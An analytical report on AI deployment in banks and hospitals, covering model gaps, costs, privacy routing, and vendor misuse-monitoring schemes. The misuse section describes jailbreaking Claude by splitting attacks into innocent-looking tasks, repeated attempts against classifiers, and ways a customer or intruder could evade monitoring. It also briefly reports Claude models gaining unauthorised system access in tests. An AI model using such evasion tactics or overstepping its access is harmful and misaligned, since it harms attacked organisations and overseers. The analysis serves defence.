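Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so an institution that refuses to run Chinese models faces a gap about twice as long.

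The gap changes with every release. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, only three points below the leader (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), probably because developers had released stronger closed models in the meantime. An average over several months is more useful for planning. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

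The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) collected scores for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and other models up to September. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual-reasoning test in which models interpreted photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on computer-security tasks.

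| Kind of task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for websites | Kimi K3 ranked first when it came out | Mozilla |
| Working through a computer's command line | Kimi K3 88.3, OpenAI's Sol 88.8 | Mozilla |
| Fixing real software problems | Kimi K3 81.2, Claude Fable 5 86.6 | Mozilla |
| Professional knowledge work | Kimi K3 92 rating points below Claude Fable 5 | Mozilla |
| Finding several facts in a text of a million tokens | DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 89% | Mozilla |
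| Visual and spatial reasoning | Open-weight models about 7 months behind | Epoch AI |
| Computer security | Open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind | Barry |

Much of the work in banks and hospitals resembles the tasks with the larger gaps. A credit file or a patient's history is long, and summarising it usefully takes professional judgement. The 92-point gap on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, means that a grader comparing two pieces of work would prefer Fable 5's about 63% of the time. That is a clear lead, but the grader would still prefer Kimi K3's more than a third of the time. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, and most of its figures come from developers' tests of their own models.

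Britain's government AI institute estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months in security work, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That gap matters to the Korean banks that want a hosted model to search their code. A model that far behind can still help an attacker. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

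These comparisons all use the largest open-weight models, but Mozilla also looked for the best models that fit on smaller machines. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best for a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, scored 23 points below. Small models have improved quickly, though, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that those small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best models from a year or less before. A hospital with one GPU should therefore expect its model to be about a year behind the best ones, rather than three months.

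### Tests on hospital work

General tests don't show whether a small model can handle a particular hospital's letters. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, each with between 8 and 24 billion weights, on French records from the university hospital in Lausanne, Switzerland. The models came from the Mistral, Phi-4, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Meditron 3 families. The researchers gave them instructions but no worked examples.

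Three of the scores in the table are F1 scores, which combine the share of real items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters, half of them with the fact | F1 of 0.998 |
| Find names, dates and other personal details | 3,687 documents | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
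| Translate from French into English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarise for doctors | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 out of 1 for overlap with a reference text |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | No letter collection became easier to read |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfied the clinicians |

The planted fact, split between two places in the letter, was that a dinosaur called Jackson is purple. Most models found it easily, but it stands out more in a medical document than a side effect would. Translation also went fairly well. Clinicians found no invented content in the 20 translations by Mistral's model, but one of the two medically trained Meditron models invented something in 11 of 20. Both Meditron models did worse than general models on most tasks, so medical training doesn't necessarily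 make a model better at hospital work.

On the personal-details task, five of the six models scored zero on names. One of them answered "John Doe" every time, perhaps because its developers had trained it to protect privacy. Xu and colleagues also tested an older, much smaller kind of language model, which the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own labelled documents, and it scored 0.94. For a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, a small specialised model can be cheaper and far better.

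These results are weak evidence against local models in general. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and adding worked examples to the prompt might have improved their results. The summary score counts shared sequences of words, so it penalises a good summary that uses different words. Xu and colleagues didn't test a hosted model on the same letters, and they cite earlier research in which GPT-4 invented or left out important details in about 40% of discharge summaries. *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026), a commercial guide from ModemGuides, recommends two newer small models for consumer hardware, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These would probably do better on the Lausanne tests, but the hospital would have to run the tests again to find out by how much.

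Surgeons in Zurich compared local and hosted models in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*. They wrote 20 questions that patients might ask after an orthopaedic operation and put each to four models. Two senior surgeons and two trainees rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Model | Where it ran | Average score (maximum 1) | Ratings that reported harmful content |
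|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Hosted | 0.949 | Under 4% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 0.937 | Under 4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Local | 0.873 | Under 4% |
| Apertus 70B | Local | 0.693 | 22.5% |

GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was only slightly worse than the hosted models and about as safe. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, was much worse. At least one rater found harmful content in 9 of its 20 answers and invented content in 11. The choice of local model therefore mattered more than the choice between local and hosted. The study used only 20 made-up questions and limited answers to five sentences, so it can't show how the models would perform on a full patient record. Newer models have since been released, including the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and the closed Claude Fable 5.2.

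### Fine-tuning on a hospital's own letters

Before small models could follow detailed instructions well, hospitals tried to compensate by training them further. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) further trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on 14,479 letters from the radiation-oncology department at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany.

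Changing all 8 billion weights would have required far more memory than the hospital had. The researchers instead used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

*W₁ = W₀ + BA*

*W₀* is one of the model's original tables of weights, and *W₁* is the adapted version. *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. Their product is a correction with the same dimensions as *W₀*. A *W₀* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, as the Erlangen team chose, they contain about 262,000 weights together, or 1.6% as many. The team also compressed the original weights during training. The work took 58 hours on workstation GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory, whereas Meta had used 1.3 million GPU-hours to create the model.

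Five doctors then rated ten new letters from 1 to 4. The letters averaged 2.9 for correctness, 2.8 for completeness, 3.3 for matching the department's style and 3.4 for practical benefit. The model had learned the titles of the department's doctors, and in one letter it dated the consultation to the Friday, apparently because it inferred that the previous day was a Sunday.

It also made a dangerous mistake in a letter about a patient with rectal cancer. She had refused a form of internal radiotherapy, but the model wrote that she had agreed to it, listed appointments and described an examination that never took place. It had learned what such letters usually contain and used that to fill a gap in the notes. Fine-tuning can also leave patients' details in the weights, which then need the same protection as the records.

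By 2026, supplying the right documents in the prompt was often a better option than fine-tuning. De Costa, Anwar and colleagues (*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, 2026) built a system for Ontario Power Generation, a publicly owned Canadian electricity company that files thousands of pages with its regulator. The system searches the filings and passes the relevant parts to a general model. The team decided against fine-tuning because the models they needed were expensive to adapt and new filings would soon make the training out of date.

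### How much memory a model needs

Memory usually determines which model an institution can run. The whole model has to fit, along with notes that it keeps on each text it is working on:

*Memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory*

Developers usually publish weights at two bytes each. Institutions can compress them to one byte with little loss of quality, and often to about half a byte with somewhat more loss. At one byte each, a model with 70 billion weights needs 70 gigabytes to store them.

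Working memory grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers in each layer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and stores 1,024 numbers in each list, at two bytes per number:

*2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token*

A patient file of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.6 gigabytes of memory. If ten doctors each open a file that size, the files need 26 gigabytes on top of the 70 for the weights. Pan and colleagues assign this model to a single GPU with 80 gigabytes, which has room for only three of the files at a time, so the other seven doctors would have to wait.

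*Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (Khalil, Heilles and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a small machine slows down when several people share it. The researchers compressed a model with 30 billion weights to about 25 gigabytes and ran it on a gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. A single user received 192 tokens a second. With four users, each received 47, and the average wait for a complete answer rose from about 10 seconds to 58. Total output hardly changed, so each additional user slowed the others down. The researchers think better serving software could improve this.

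Old hardware can increase the memory a model needs. The Lausanne hospital's GPUs couldn't handle the two-byte format that some models were published in, so its software expanded each of those models' weights to four bytes. A model with 24 billion weights would then need 96 gigabytes, more than the 72 on the hospital's three GPUs, and part of it would have to sit in slower ordinary memory.

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion for each token. According to OpenAI's own figures, repeated in Acta Verum, it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU because OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about half a byte each.

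Kimi K3.1 Pro is too expensive for most institutions to run locally. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" model, or roughly 3 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights would fill 38 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, or 19 at half a byte. At $15,000 per GPU, the price Pan and colleagues used in 2025, the GPUs alone would cost between $285,000 and $570,000. That would be affordable for a large bank but probably not for a district hospital.

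### When the hardware pays for itself

The basic calculation is short:

*Months to break even = hardware cost ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly running cost)*

If the running cost is higher than the hosted bill, the hardware never pays for itself.

A hospital that wants to draft letters could run GPT-OSS 120B on its own server instead of using GPT-6.1 Sol, one of OpenAI's hosted models. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* prices a server with four Nvidia A100 GPUs at $150,000. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison. If a doctor sends it 2,000 tokens of notes and gets back a 500-token letter, the hospital pays 0.4 cents for the notes and 0.5 cents for the letter, a total of 0.9 cents.

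Pan and colleagues estimate that two A100s produce 220 tokens a second with GPT-OSS 120B, so four should produce 440. That is enough for about 38,000 letters in a 12-hour day. The costs in the table are for a 30-day month and include $324 for electricity (3 kilowatts around the clock at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour). The last column also includes $5,000 a month for half of an engineer's time. The electricity use and the wage are assumptions, and both vary by country.

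| Letters a day | Share of capacity | Monthly hosted bill | Break-even without staff | Break-even with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 | 100% | $10,260 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 19,000 | 50% | $5,130 | 31 months | Never |
| 9,500 | 25% | $2,565 | 67 months | Never |
| 3,800 | 10% | $1,026 | Almost 18 years | Never |

The hospital has to produce almost 20,000 letters a day just to cover wages and electricity. No ordinary hospital discharges that many patients, so this one would have to find many other uses for the model. It could save on wages if its IT staff had time to spare, or if several hospitals shared one server.

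Hardware has also become more expensive. These servers need a lot of memory, and memory chips are scarce in 2026 because AI data centres buy so many of them. If that added 30% to the server's price, the best-case payback time with staff included would rise from 30 months to 40. Adding a second server to cover breakdowns would raise it to 65 months even at the old price, by which time the first server would be close to retirement.

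The calculation may underestimate the server's capacity, because serving software can process many requests together. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* describes a server with four A100s that handles 15 requests per second, or about 3,800 output tokens per second, though with smaller models. With higher capacity, a busy institution could spread the cost over several times as many requests, but one with few requests would gain nothing because it already has spare capacity.

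The comparison also assumes that both models write equally good letters, which probably favours the local model. At 500 letters a day, the hosted model costs the hospital $4.50 a day. If doctors needed one extra minute to correct each of the local model's letters, the hospital would lose more than eight hours of their time a day. When a professional has to check the output, a small difference in quality can easily outweigh the whole computing bill.

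Developers who use open-weight models report similar difficulties. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance and updates, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Projects with open-weight models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach everyday use than those with closed models. Mozilla attributes this gap to poor tools.

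### Why published estimates look better

Pan and colleagues used the same formula for their estimates, which range from nine days to almost six years across 54 combinations of open-weight and hosted models. But they counted only the cost of GPUs and electricity, and assumed that the GPUs run at full speed throughout an eight-hour day.

The shortest payback time is nine days, for a model with 32 billion weights that runs on a $2,000 gaming GPU and replaces Claude 4 Opus at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. The current Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. At Opus 5.5's prices, the same GPU would take about a month to pay for itself. That is still quick, but the buyer would be replacing one of the best available models with one that fits on a gaming GPU.

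Their advice to small firms depends heavily on assuming full use. They recommend the same 32-billion-weight model to firms that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and estimate that it breaks even with GPT-5 in 2.3 months, but that estimate assumes about 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, breaking even would take almost two and a half years.

The break-even time also depends on the mix of input and output, because hosted services charge more for output. Pan and colleagues assume twice as much output as input and find that GPT-OSS 120B breaks even with GPT-5 in 31 months. An institution that summarises documents has far more input than output. With twice as much input as output and the same total number of tokens, breaking even would take about 53 months.

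*From Overloaded to Guaranteed* presents a much stronger case for local hardware. It estimates that a mid-sized hospital making 648,000 requests a day would pay about $900,000 a year for GPT-4o, six times the price of the server, though its introduction puts the hosted bill at $1.5 million. At a hospital the size of the one in Magdeburg, that volume would mean 118 requests per employee per day, and most employees in Magdeburg hadn't registered to use the model.

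The comparison is also between unequal models. GPT-4o was among the best models of 2024, while the researchers tested their system with models of 7 to 30 billion weights. Small hosted models are very cheap. In *ComplianceGate*, a paper on dividing work between models, Dey (2026) paid $0.000024 to $0.00003 for a 100-token answer from such a model. At that price, the hospital's output would cost about $15,000 to $18,000 a year, plus a smaller amount for input. The $150,000 server would take many years to pay for itself, even without counting electricity and staff.

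Local hardware often costs more in a like-for-like comparison. An institution may still want it for privacy, for continuity or because the law requires it.

### Routing requests between local and hosted models

Some institutions might keep sensitive requests on their own machines and send the rest to a stronger hosted model. This is called routing. A bank could do this manually by telling staff which tool to use for which job, but people forget and make mistakes. An automatic router checks each request and sends it to the appropriate model.

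Dey built a router for banks around a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. It has 134 million weights and takes about 7 milliseconds per request, far less time than a language model needs to answer. It works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the request before any language model receives it.
2. It judges whether the request is simple, medium or complex, and whether it contains personal data. This gives six possible labels.
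3. If the classifier is less than 80% confident in its label, the router treats the request as complex and personal.
4. Requests with personal data go to a local model. The others can go to a model elsewhere, with simple questions going to a small, cheap one.

Dey trained the classifier on 50,000 examples from finance and reports that it picks the right one of the six labels 99.2% of the time, with "near-perfect" detection of personal data. He doesn't describe the requests behind these figures, so it is hard to tell how closely they resemble a real bank's traffic.

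Dey describes a separate test with 600 requests in much more detail. The requests included banking FAQs, regulatory questions and system-design problems, and he ran all of them in one American region of Amazon's cloud. The test measured speed and cost, not privacy. With equal numbers of simple, medium and complex requests, routing cut the cost by 33% compared with sending everything to one large model, less than the 52% his formula predicts for this mix. The saving came from using smaller hosted models, and he didn't include the cost of a local server.

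At one million requests, 99.2% accuracy means 8,000 wrong labels. Many of them would do no harm to privacy. If the classifier mistakes a simple question for a complex one, the bank pays slightly too much, and if it sees personal data where there is none, the customer may get an answer from a weaker model. A leak happens only when the classifier misses personal data and the router sends it out:

*Leaks = requests × share with personal data × share of those that the classifier misses*

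If a fifth of the million requests contain personal data and the classifier misses 1% of them, 2,000 requests with personal data leave the bank. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the number falls to 200. The confidence rule may catch some of these, but not the ones the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

The seriousness of a leak depends on which rules apply to the bank. A European bank with a proper contract for the hosted model may have broken only its own policy, while an Indian bank that sent payment data to a provider that keeps logs abroad for 30 days might have broken the law.

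Real documents are probably harder than Dey's test requests, which averaged between 6 and 33 tokens. His classifier handles only English and reads only the first 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The discharge letters in Lausanne were 1,000 to 3,000 words long. If a doctor pastes one in after a long instruction, the patient's name may fall outside that limit. An engineer could run the classifier on the document piece by piece, but each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

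The specialised model in Lausanne scored 0.95 on names but only 0.79 on addresses and 0.74 on ages, which suggests what to expect from real records. Routing is easier in one respect, because the classifier has to detect only one personal detail in a letter to keep the whole letter local. It may still miss letters that identify someone only indirectly.

A safer method is to route text by its source. The hospital could keep everything from the patient-record system on local machines and use the classifier only for questions that staff type. Ontario Power Generation routes by type of content. The company doesn't allow sensitive regulatory data to leave Canada, and when de Costa and colleagues built its system, their main provider couldn't process images there. The system therefore sends charts and scanned pages to a different model hosted in Canada, which turns them into text for the main model.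 This second model is worse at general reasoning, but the researchers found it good enough for reading charts.

Routing can make a local server harder to justify financially. If the hospital in the example processed only a quarter of its 38,000 daily requests locally, the server would replace a hosted bill of $2,565 a month, less than half the cost of running it. The hospital would still pay for the other three quarters. A smaller machine would cost less, but it would probably mean using a weaker model for the most sensitive documents.

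## How misuse is detected when the developer cannot see the traffic

A bank that sends requests to a hosted model usually lets the developer check them for misuse. If the developer can't keep the text, it can only check each request as it passes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both decided this wasn't enough for their strongest models. Anthropic first made customers accept having their text stored for 30 days, and many regulated customers objected. Both companies then built systems in which software searches logs controlled by the customer, without the developer's employees reading them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server has only its own checks. There is little published evidence on how well any of these arrangements work.

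### What zero data retention means in practice

Under zero data retention, Anthropic stores no prompts or answers, but it still runs automated checks on each request and keeps the results to enforce its usage policy. It might therefore know that a bank's account triggered a filter 40 times on Tuesday without being able to look up what anyone typed.

Zero data retention doesn't cover every feature of Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a file that a hospital uploads for repeated use stays on Anthropic's servers until it expires or someone deletes it. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many documents together, for 29 days. Customers with zero data retention can usually still use these features, but their data then follows each feature's ordinary storage rules. The HIPAA setting, by contrast, rejects most requests that use an excluded feature.

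The chat windows in Anthropic's Team and Enterprise products don't qualify for zero data retention. Even if a bank has negotiated zero data retention for the software its engineers build, Anthropic may still store everything the bank's other employees type into the chat window.

Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention. OpenAI has a narrower exception. It keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report under American law, and its employees review them.

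### Why checking one request at a time isn't enough

Filters that look at single requests can work well. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information out of a Claude model. The filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and the model refused only slightly more ordinary requests.

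But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 4.4%, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a filter that catches one variant of a request will tend to catch similar ones.

A developer may be able to notice this attack without stored text, because most of the failed attempts would have set off the filter and a count of blocked requests would make the account stand out. Stored text matters more when every request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation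 asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might have good reasons to ask any of these questions. Together they may point to an attack, but a filter that discards each conversation can't connect them.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

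Agents can also cause harm when nobody intends it. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and checking one step in isolation doesn't show whether that step follows the instructions. Deleting a folder, for example, is ordinary maintenance unless the user told the agent an hour earlier to leave that folder alone. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests, so these incidents don't show how often an agent at a bank would do the same.

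### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for both. Suppose a thief steals the login of a software engineer at a bank and spends a week asking Claude the questions in Houze's example. Anthropic stores the conversations, or Amazon or Google does if the bank uses Claude through their clouds. Software looks for patterns across the stored text. If it flags the thief's conversations, a small group of approved Anthropic employees may read them, and Anthropic records each reading in a log that the readers can't change. Anthropic can then suspend the account. It deletes unflagged text after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

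*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), from the research firm Forrester, warned customers that the 30-day retention rule overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated and that they couldn't opt out. It also pointed out that a bank's software suppliers could switch to one of these models overnight, before the bank had assessed it. The bank's text might then be stored for 30 days even though the bank hadn't chosen the model.

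The bank could limit which of its systems this affected. Anthropic let customers turn on storage for a single workspace, which has its own settings, and keep zero data retention everywhere else. Engineers could use Fable 5 on source code in that workspace while an older Claude model summarised customer complaints in another.

The GDPR lets a processor store personal data under a suitable contract. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was therefore too broad in reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models because storing the data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. Customers raised more practical objections with Anthropic. If another company stores a bank's data, the bank has to tell its own clients, change contracts and audit the new store. Some rules also limit who may read legally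 privileged documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. Customers have already trained and cleared their own employees to read them, but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic had expected this reaction. In an August risk report, it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't adopt one.

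### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that *The Wall Street Journal* saw it as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks.

If the thief used an OpenAI model instead, the conversations would go into storage that the bank controls. OpenAI's software would scan related conversations there for a pattern. The bank would get a full alert, while OpenAI would learn only the type of activity and its severity, which it could use to decide whether to restrict or suspend the account. The bank's security team would look up the conversations, find the stolen login and block it.

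If the software wrongly flagged the bank engineer's security work as misuse, the bank could appeal. OpenAI can't see the conversations, so the bank would probably have to share some of them to support its appeal, but it would otherwise keep them private.

In a second version, OpenAI stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's employees cannot read the text, but its software must be able to.

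Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both depend on some record of past requests but differ over who should hold the evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Customers still have to keep the text themselves under this form of "zero" retention.

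OpenAI promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By November, its documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option, with a setup guide and a reference to an appendix of the white paper. The documentation did not include a launch date or number of customers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met its deadline or how many institutions use the system.

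The documentation also allows OpenAI to deny a particular customer zero data retention on a particular model, if it tells the customer in writing beforehand. Under what it calls Private Retention, OpenAI then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own servers, and employees don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, employees may read flagged text. OpenAI can therefore impose on a single customer roughly the same terms that Anthropic imposed on everyone in June.

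### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, so it had probably started work well before OpenAI's preview. EFS changed who stores the data, but The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* pointed out that customers still have to store it for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

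With EFS fully switched on, the stolen login would leave this trail:

1. The thief's prompt reaches Claude. The ordinary filters check it as it passes and may block it.
2. The prompt and answer go to the bank's own cloud account, in a form that Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. The bank encrypts the stored text with its own key, sets the access rules and logs who reads it.
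4. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of recent traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen logins, and agents that go beyond what their users wanted.
5. When the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank can feed it into the system its security team already uses for other alerts.
6. The bank's employees look up the conversations and block the login.

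Anthropic runs the monitoring software when a bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic. When the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the software, and the data stays inside that company's cloud.

The public beta began in late November without support for Microsoft's platform. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that Anthropic may withdraw, for example after misuse.

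Customers have to switch on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. If a hospital sets up the storage but not the automated review, Anthropic's employees may still be able to read flagged text. Anthropic's general retention terms also allow it to keep flagged text even under zero data retention, which seems to conflict with the promise that no copy remains. The hospital should therefore ask for written confirmation of how the two-year rule for flagged text applies to EFS.

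EFS also disables some features. Customers who use it can't submit new batch jobs, such as an overnight job to process a bank's complaints from that day, or use Anthropic's hosted agents. If a bank uses its own key, the newest models can't guarantee answers in a fixed format, which the bank's other software may need. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data. This should be cheap for text, since a bank that makes 100,000 requests a day, with about 2,500 tokens in each exchange, would store roughly one gigabyte a day.

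| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are prompts stored? | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls | OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic or the cloud company; some customers can add their own | Customer, if it chooses | Customer | Customer, under the August plan |
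| What does the software read? | Up to 30 days of prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers | Related conversations | Related conversations |
| What does an alert contain? | A flag that can lead staff to the text | A case without prompts or answers | Full alert for the customer; type and severity for OpenAI | The same |
| Who reads flagged text? | Approved staff of Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's staff, if it chooses | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
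| Who can suspend the account? | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer can block a user; the provider can probably still suspend the customer | OpenAI; the customer can block a user | The same |

Amazon, Google or Microsoft will often host the customer's storage, so an American legal order could require disclosure of conversation logs that wouldn't exist under ordinary zero data retention. A European hospital mainly worried about foreign orders may prefer an older model that can be used without logging.

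### What outsiders can't verify

A bank can check which text arrives in its storage, and its access logs should show when the monitoring software reads that text. The bank can't see what happens to the text inside the developer's systems before or after that. A white paper can explain the design but can't prove that the servers implement it, so the bank has to trust the developer that no copy remains, that no employee can look at the text, and that the alert contains only what the developer promised.

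In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and attested hardware, which can prove what program it is running, give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Developers need to update their filters whenever attackers find a new trick, and somebody has to inspect each new program. Attestation can show that the program is the one the inspector approved, but not that the inspector understood it. When a check fails, engineers investigating the incident will want to read text they had agreed not to access.

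Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how good the detection is, and a bank can't work out how many people it needs to handle the alerts.

Independent assessors may eventually provide some of these numbers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will evaluate from the inside the company's models and safeguards, including its monitoring systems. One of them could usefully plant realistic attacks in a willing bank's logs and publish how many the software found.

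### When the customer ignores an alert or is the attacker

Both new schemes depend on the customer being honest and having enough staff to review alerts. Help Net Security warned security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Suppose a bank makes 100,000 requests a day and a thief sends 20 of them. A filter that catches 90% of the thief's requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would produce 18 real alerts and about 500 false ones. Checking them at three minutes each would take almost 26 hours a day, or more than three full-time employees. EFS is meant to group alerts by account and report only patterns, which should shorten the queue a lot, but nobody has published by how much.

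If the bank ignores its alerts, OpenAI still gets the type and severity of each one and can suspend the account. Anthropic's launch announcement says that flags go directly to the customer, but it doesn't say whether Anthropic gets a copy or what Anthropic does if the customer never responds.

A dishonest customer is harder to handle. A company could apply for zero data retention, use the model to attack others and discard its own alerts. An intruder who controlled an honest bank's cloud account might try to delete the logs. Anthropic says, at least of its temporary arrangement, that its usage policy, live filters and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and that it can end the arrangement. It also decides which customers are eligible. OpenAI can move a suspicious customer to Safety Retention and have its employees read the flagged text. But it has promised to notify the customer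 in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop. The misuse on OpenAI's service would then end, but the evidence might be lost.

It is also unclear how well these systems can link requests across customers. A thief with stolen logins at ten banks could ask each bank's model one harmless-looking question. When Anthropic held all the logs, it could in principle connect the ten requests. If each bank's text stays in its own storage, the software would have to carry some information from one bank to another, which the banks might object to. The banks could also share warnings with each other, as they already do for other kinds of attack.

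### Open-weight and air-gapped models

When a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server, the developer receives no prompts, alerts or user counts, and can't suspend anyone. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train those refusals away.

Criminals can download the same model themselves, so the danger is mostly to the hospital, whose copy may have access to patient records. Someone with a stolen login might ask it for every patient with a certain diagnosis, and a badly instructed agent might overwrite the medication lists for half the ward.

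Air-gapping keeps out thieves who can't get into the building and keeps an agent from reaching outside systems, but it doesn't stop an employee with a legitimate login. A closed model adds another concern, because its weights aren't public and it may be much stronger than anything a criminal can download. On an isolated network, the developer depends on the customer's promises, as Anthropic does with the classified version of Claude.

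### What an institution can run itself

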